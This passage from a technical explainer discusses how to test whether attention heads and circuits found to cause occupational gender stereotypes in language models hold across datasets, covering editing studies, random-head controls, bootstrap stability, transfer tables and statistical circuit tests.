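They also tried to make editing resemble tracing as closely as possible, by adding noise to the subject and requiring the edit to restore the correct answer. The tracing effect then predicted the edit's success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. A localisation may therefore be more informative about an edit that reverses the intervention used to find it than about other edits. Fine-tuning on balanced text is quite unlike swapping "nurse" for "man", so we shouldn't expect indirect effects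 to predict exactly where fine-tuning works best.

### Later tests

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that some localisation methods are more useful than others. The paper distinguishes components that help to produce the answer from those that retrieve the fact. If an edit changes only the components that help to produce the answer, the model may still give the old answer when the question has a different format, and further training can restore what the edit removed. Edits to the components that retrieve the fact were more robust in both respects. For bias, this suggests that changing late heads that produce "she" at the end of a sentence could leave the stereotype intact for questions that don't require a pronoun. None of the gender bias studies above tested this.

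*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines the same question in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing, gradients and ablation largely agreed on where the models recall facts, and rank correlations with tracing were at least 0.90. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. But the paper finds that this relationship depends on the model, and recommends measuring the success of edits directly.

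The result for LLaDA compares layers, whereas Hase and colleagues' correlations compare facts within a layer, so the two findings conflict less sharply than they appear to. Tracing could identify a layer that is good on average but fail to show which layer is best for a particular fact. Studies of bias also average over many prompts, so the comparison between layers is closer to what they do.

### Random heads that work just as well

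Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successfully changing a model's behaviour by editing certain attention heads shows that the behaviour is located in those heads. They repeated an earlier experiment that made Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 heads. The method trains a classifier on each head's activity, selects the heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adds to each selected head's activity the average difference between its activity on true and false answers.

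The selected heads worked much better than 16 sets of random heads, many of which had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence for the localisation than it first appeared, because the method used the same activity to choose the heads and to design the edit. If a head doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones well, the average difference in its activity between them is a poor edit for that head, even if a better edit would work there.

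Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning its attention layers without restricting the changes to particular heads. Editing random heads often worked just as well. They then tried editing single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five each achieved the same result on its own, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

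The experiment shows that a large effect at a small number of heads is weak evidence for a localisation. It doesn't show that heads found by activation patching are no better than random ones, because that search used probing. The comparison with random heads by Chintam and colleagues is somewhat more informative, because they trained both sets of heads on the same text for the same objective. But they used only ten random heads, and an objective aimed directly at reducing bias might have worked on those heads too.

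### Repairing the wrong head

In the two-headed model, the stereotype comes entirely from head S, which adds −1 after "nurse" and +1 after "doctor". But a search that replaces the professions with "man" and "woman" selects head G.

Suppose researchers fine-tune G until it adds +1 after "nurse" and −1 after "doctor". Both scores become 0, so the measured bias disappears. S still responds to the stereotype as before, but G cancels its effect. The repair might also transfer to other sentences about nurses and doctors. The fine-tuning has worked as a treatment, although the localisation picked out the wrong head.

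A localisation that is correct for one dataset can also fail to reduce bias on another. If researchers find head S and set its output to zero, the bias disappears from prompts such as "The nurse said that". In a WinoBias sentence, the model might rely on a different head, one that attends from "she" to the person who fits the stereotype, and removing S would then leave the bias in place.

An edit can also fail on the second dataset because it is too weak, because another component takes over, or because that dataset measures something else. Failure counts against the broader claim that the same components cause the bias in both datasets, but only if the edit clearly removed the bias from the first. In the experiment by Chintam and colleagues, training the heads from the learned mask lowered the score on Professions only from 0.84 to 0.81. Most of the bias remained in the sentences used to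 find the heads, so the small change on WinoBias is weak evidence about whether those heads matter there.

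## How can one test whether a localised component holds across datasets?

Repairing a component tests a localisation only indirectly, because the repair can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to where the bias is. Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged, search for components on several datasets that differ in known ways, and measure how well each result holds on the other datasets. None of the social bias studies described so far did all of this, but researchers have used most of the steps separately. This section uses the example of gender stereotypes about occupations in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads.

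### Datasets that differ in one respect

The test starts with a base dataset and several variants that each change one property. The table shows one prompt pair from each dataset, but every dataset would contain many occupations.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Change from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The nurse said that | The doctor said that | none |
| Template | The nurse cried because | The doctor cried because | rest of the sentence |
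| Attribute word | The librarian said that | The engineer said that | occupations |
| Counterfactual word | The nurse said that | The man said that | replacement |
| Explicit cue | The female nurse said that | The male nurse said that | stated gender |

If the base and template datasets lead to different heads, the occupations and replacement words can't explain the difference. Comparing the studies by Chintam and colleagues and by Vig and colleagues didn't allow such a conclusion, because almost everything differed between them.

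The explicit-cue dataset changes more than one property, since adding "female" also makes the sentence longer. Another dataset with "The young nurse said that" and "The young doctor said that" would show how much of the difference comes from having an extra adjective.

Before searching, researchers should also set aside some occupations and at least one whole template for use only in the final test. This guards against choosing heads, or a number of heads, that suit only the prompts used in the search. Li and Subramani searched on 1,000 prompts per task and measured the effect of ablation on 200 others. Alam tested the selected heads on 80 questions that repeated no combination of groups and trait from the search.

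Each dataset also has to make the model show the bias. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that can check this before a search for components. It grades a dataset green, yellow or red. Among other things, it checks whether the two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, whether the model gives the expected answer often enough, and whether the logits differ clearly between the prompts.

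The check takes little compute compared with a search, but it doesn't measure whether a pair isolates the stereotype. The pair nurse/man could well get a green grade, because "man" so strongly affects which pronoun the model predicts. For bias, the "expected answer" is also the stereotyped pronoun, so a researcher who improves the grade by removing prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability to the other pronoun will end up studying only prompts that already produce the stereotype.

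By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs whose prompts differ in length. In one example from Seth and colleagues, it kept 265 of 334 rows. In a study of nationality, this rule could remove mainly nationalities with long names, so researchers should report which groups it removed.

### Repeating the search on new samples

The second step is to measure how much the list of components changes when only the sample of prompts changes, because low overlap between datasets is hard to interpret without this comparison.

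Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from a dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample was as large as the original. They then ran the search on that sample, repeated the process 100 times and averaged the Jaccard index over pairs of circuits. Their tasks were the sentences about John and Mary, verb agreement and the dates of a war, and their models were GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

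On average, the index was 0.56 between bootstrap samples, 0.79 between newly generated datasets and 0.80 between reworded ones. This doesn't show that wording matters less than sampling, partly because the averages cover different tasks (Méloux and colleagues did not reword the prompts for verb agreement). *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found almost no overlap between some groups of templates for that task. But an overlap of 0.5 between two datasets may be no lower than the overlap between two searches on the same dataset.

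The instability starts with the effects of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact patching effect of an edge varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The uncertainty of an average over n independent prompts is roughly

relative standard error = (standard deviation / mean) / √n

so if the standard deviation equals the mean, the error is about 22% of the score with 20 prompts and 4.5% with 500. Heads whose scores differ by less than this can easily change places.

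To test whether a result would hold with other professions in a bias dataset built from templates, it is better to resample whole professions, each with all its templates, than individual prompts. Each profession in the Professions dataset appears in 17 templates, so a bootstrap sample of prompts will almost always contain every profession and can't show what would happen with others.

A fair test of whether two datasets differ also needs samples of equal size, with the same degree of overlap between occupations in each comparison. One way is to split the occupations into two halves, then compare the base dataset's list of components for the first half with its own list for the second half and with the template dataset's list for the second half. If the first comparison gives an overlap of 0.60 and the second gives 0.57, there is little evidence that the template matters. If the second gives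 0.20 over many random splits, the template almost certainly affects which components the search finds.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold is strict for short lists of heads. Two top-ten lists have an index of 9/11, or 0.82, if they share nine heads, but 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight.

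The same threshold is easier to reach for large circuits. Seth and colleagues report indices of 0.80 and 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B on two tasks, using three samples per task. For at least one of these tasks, the circuit kept 371 of the model's 528 components, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.54 by chance.

The computing time depends mainly on the search method. On GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues needed 87 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit with EAP-IG and 3,322 seconds with ACDC. At those speeds, repeating the process for 100 samples from each of five datasets would take about 12 hours with EAP-IG and 19 days with ACDC.

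Resampling can't show whether a result depends on the search settings, because those stay the same in every sample. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of their search on the war dates with an instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model's predictions about equally often (19% to 20%), yet one of these six overlapped very little with the median circuit (Jaccard index 0.086). Researchers should therefore use the same settings on every dataset and repeat the comparison with at least one other method.

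The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues can help researchers choose a localisation method, but its datasets are fixed, so they can't use it to check a particular list of attention heads found to cause bias.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two searches each pick k of N heads at random, they share k²/N heads on average. Two top-ten lists from GPT-2 small would thus share 100/144, or 0.69 heads, and two top-five lists would share 25/144, or 0.17. The probability of sharing exactly j heads is

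P(j) = C(k, j) × C(N − k, k − j) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For two top-five lists, this gives 83.6% for no shared heads, 15.5% for one and about 0.9% for two or more. For two top-ten lists, the probability of three or more is about 2.3%.

The student who compared names with stated gender found two shared heads among the top five. That is more than we would expect from chance by this calculation, which assumes that the two lists are independent and that every head is equally likely to appear on either. But real searches favour certain layers. Both of the student's lists contain two heads from layer 7, one from layer 8 and one from layer 9. The fifth head is in layer 4 on one list and layer 5 on the other.

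If we draw random lists that keep these layers, the expected overlap rises from 0.17 to 0.5:

expected overlap = (2 × 2)/12 + (1 × 1)/12 + (1 × 1)/12 = 0.5

The probability of sharing two or more heads rises from 0.9% to about 6.8%. The overlap could therefore arise simply because both searches tend to select heads from the same middle layers. Even within a layer, some heads affect almost any prediction, so they tend to appear on every list. Comparing both lists with the top heads for an unrelated task, such as verb agreement, helps identify these heads.

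Even an overlap well above chance wouldn't show that the heads do the same thing in both datasets, and in the student's ablations they did not.

### A transfer table

The fourth step tests this by running each circuit on every dataset. Each cell of the resulting table gives a circuit's faithfulness, calculated from scores on the test dataset only. A value of 0 corresponds to full patching, in which every component has its counterfactual value. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2.0 in favour of the stereotyped pronoun, full patching gives −1.0, and the circuit gives 1.5. The faithfulness is then (1.5 + 1.0)/(2.0 + 1.0), or 0.83.

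Here is an invented table for three of the datasets above, with circuits of equal size:

| Circuit found on | Tested on base | Tested on new template | Tested on "man" as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| New template | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| "Man" as replacement | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The diagonal shows how well each circuit works on prompts from its own dataset that were held out from the search. If a diagonal value were low, the circuit wouldn't explain even the behaviour used to find it, so the rest of its row would be of little use.

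The most useful comparisons are within a column, where the test prompts are the same. On the new template, the base circuit scores 0.83 and the new template's circuit scores 0.88. If repeated searches on the new template vary by 0.05, a gap of this size is not evidence of a difference. On the base dataset, the new template's circuit scores only 0.58, compared with 0.90 for the base circuit. The base circuit may contain a component that is needed only for the base prompts.

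The last column is easy to misread. The base circuit scores only 0.30 there, although the original sentence is still "The nurse said that". The only change is that components outside the circuit now take their values from a sentence about a man. The two-headed model shows the same pattern:

| Circuit | "Doctor" as replacement | "Man" as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Head S (stereotype) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
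| Head G (definitional gender) | 0.00 | 0.75 |

S causes all of the model's preference for "she" after "nurse", but scores only 0.25 when the replacement is "man", because G is outside the circuit in that test and pushes the model strongly towards "he". Researchers who change the counterfactual word should therefore fill in the table again using the same replacement values for both datasets, such as each component's average over the base dataset. With these averages, S scores 1 and G scores 0 on the "nurse" prompts in both datasets.

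The choice of replacement value can change the results a great deal. Seth and colleagues found a circuit in Gemma-2-2B for the sentences about John and Mary. Its faithfulness was 1.00 when they patched the rest of the model and 0.24 when they set the rest to zero. The same switch lowered the faithfulness of a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.85 to −2.61. The table should keep negative values, because rounding them up to zero would hide that the circuit reversed the behaviour.

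CircuitKIT can produce a transfer table automatically. For a single pair of tasks, its default transfer score divides the raw score on the second task by the raw score on the first. This ratio can be low simply because the model shows a weaker stereotype on the second dataset. Dividing one faithfulness score by the other instead fixes this, but a circuit that scores 0.3 on both datasets would still get a perfect ratio of 1.

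Filling in the table for five datasets takes five searches and 25 evaluations. The completed table still can't show whether a circuit has one general mechanism or a separate mechanism for each dataset.

### Matched random sets and other controls

A circuit may transfer because almost any set of components of that size would. In the fifth step, researchers therefore repeat the tests with matched random sets. Alam matched the layer of each selected head, whereas Li and Subramani matched the number of attention heads and MLP layers, and drew only from components outside the circuit. Li and Subramani then computed

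necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without circuit) / accuracy of full model

On Boolean logic, many of the same heads and MLP layers recurred from prompt to prompt, but removing them did little more harm than removing others. Finding the same components repeatedly therefore does not show that they are necessary.

Ten random sets are enough to reveal a wide spread like the one in Alam's audit, but not enough for a conventional significance test. If r of n random sets do at least as well as the circuit, a simple estimate of the p-value is

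p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

With ten sets, p can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the circuit outperforms them all. A p of 0.05 requires at least 19 sets, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

If a set of heads has no effect on a second dataset, researchers also need a positive control, an intervention that should have an effect, to check that their experiment could have detected one. For example, Alam ablated the heads that scored highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones, and the models became much less likely to decline to choose a group. For a transfer table, a simple positive control is to find a circuit on half of a dataset and test it on the other half.

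A programming error can also look like a negative result. In one of Alam's early runs, the code that should have switched off the heads had become detached without raising an error, so the results looked the same as if the heads didn't matter. Alam then required every ablation to change the next-token probabilities by a minimum amount and to alter the generated text.

The last control uses an unrelated task, as Li and Subramani do when they compare a task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks. For gender bias, researchers could ablate heads found using a verb agreement task and measure the pronoun ratio. If this changes the ratio as much as ablating the "bias heads" does, the "bias heads" are probably general-purpose heads. Researchers should also check each pronoun separately to rule out general damage.

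### The spread across prompts

The sixth step is to report the median, the quartiles and the share of prompts on which the circuit reverses the model's preference, separately for each template and each direction of the stereotype. An average faithfulness of 0.8 can mean that the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour on every prompt, or all of it on 80% of the prompts and none on the rest. If it fails only on prompts about stereotypically male occupations, it explains only part of the bias.

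*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that very poor faithfulness on single prompts often comes from how researchers define the measure. Suppose a circuit falls 0.1 short of the full model's score on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, the full model's score differs by 2.0 between the original and the fully patched run, so the faithfulness is 0.95. On the second, the full model's score differs by only 0.05, so the faithfulness is −1.

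Reporting the shortfall in logits alongside the ratio solves most of this problem. Excluding prompts with a small difference would also remove the extreme values, but in a study of bias those are the prompts on which the model barely stereotypes. Without them, the study would measure how the model treats the occupations it stereotypes rather than occupations in general.

### Formal tests for a circuit

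Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for several of these questions. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60% in their experiments).
- **Independence:** once researchers remove the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
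- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six published circuits. Two circuits in networks built to run a known program passed all three. The other four had been found in trained models. Of these, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The John and Mary circuit and the war dates circuit, both in GPT-2 small, passed none. About 20% of the edges in the first and 50% in the second could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

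Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. At a significance level of 5%, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits that Shi and colleagues drew. Both GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the circuit for Python documentation failed when they came from the whole model.

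The sufficiency test is the most useful of the five for comparing datasets, because researchers can run it on every cell of a transfer table. It requires evaluating 100 random circuits on each dataset, but no new searches.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data don't provide enough evidence against it, so with a small bias dataset of, say, 20 prompts, almost any circuit might pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure. The equivalence test also counts only which score is higher, not by how much. All five tests use one dataset at a time, so a circuit could pass them on Professions but have no effect on WinoBias.

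### Moving a head's value into another prompt

Researchers may want to claim that an attention head carries the same information in several datasets, such as the stereotype about nurses, as well as that it matters in each. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims of this kind for heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

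Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence: ablating a head damages the behaviour, a simple classifier can read the relevant information from the head's activity, restoring the head's original value repairs the damage, and inserting its value from one prompt into another makes the model carry out the first prompt's task. In eight cases, a head or group of heads passed the first three tests, but none clearly passed the fourth.

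One of these cases shows why the fourth test needs controls. In Qwen's calculations with times, restoring a single head repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Inserting the head's value from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control value from a prompt that asked for the same calculation as the target raised it by 1.34. The head was carrying something about the prompt in general, not the instruction to add. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer.

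For a suspected stereotype head, researchers could insert its value at the last word of several sentences into the run on "The broadcaster cried because", assuming that the model treats broadcasters as neutral:

| Source of the inserted value | Expected result if the head carries the stereotype |
|---|---|
| The nurse said that | "she" becomes more likely |
| The librarian said that | "she" becomes more likely |
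| The broadcaster said that | little change |
| The woman said that | little change |

If the value from "The broadcaster said that" has as large an effect as the value from "The nurse said that", the head is responding to the template. If only the value from "The woman said that" has an unexpected effect, the head may carry gender information from any source, or just the prediction "she". That head could still help cause the bias, but calling it specific to stereotypes would be wrong.

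This test requires carefully matched source and target prompts. A failure is hard to interpret because the method may miss information that the rest of the prompt overrides. In Quirke's positive control, inserting an internal state already known to represent a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. A neutral occupation leaves the pronoun open, so tests of stereotypes may be closer to the case in which the method worked.

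The full set of controls covered only attention heads and only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 items per task and fixed templates. Quirke therefore doesn't rule out that the models have a transferable state, which might be in MLP layers or spread over many components.

### A reporting checklist

A study that claims to have found the components behind a bias should report:

- every template, occupation and counterfactual word, and the number of prompts lost to filtering
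- which occupations and templates the search never used
- the component type, patched position, replacement value, score and selection rule, all identical across datasets
- the overlap between repeated searches on one dataset, next to the overlap between datasets and the overlap expected by chance within the same layers
- the full transfer table, including negative values, for at least two kinds of replacement value
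- the results of every matched random set, a positive control and an unrelated task
- the spread across prompts, by template and by direction of the stereotype
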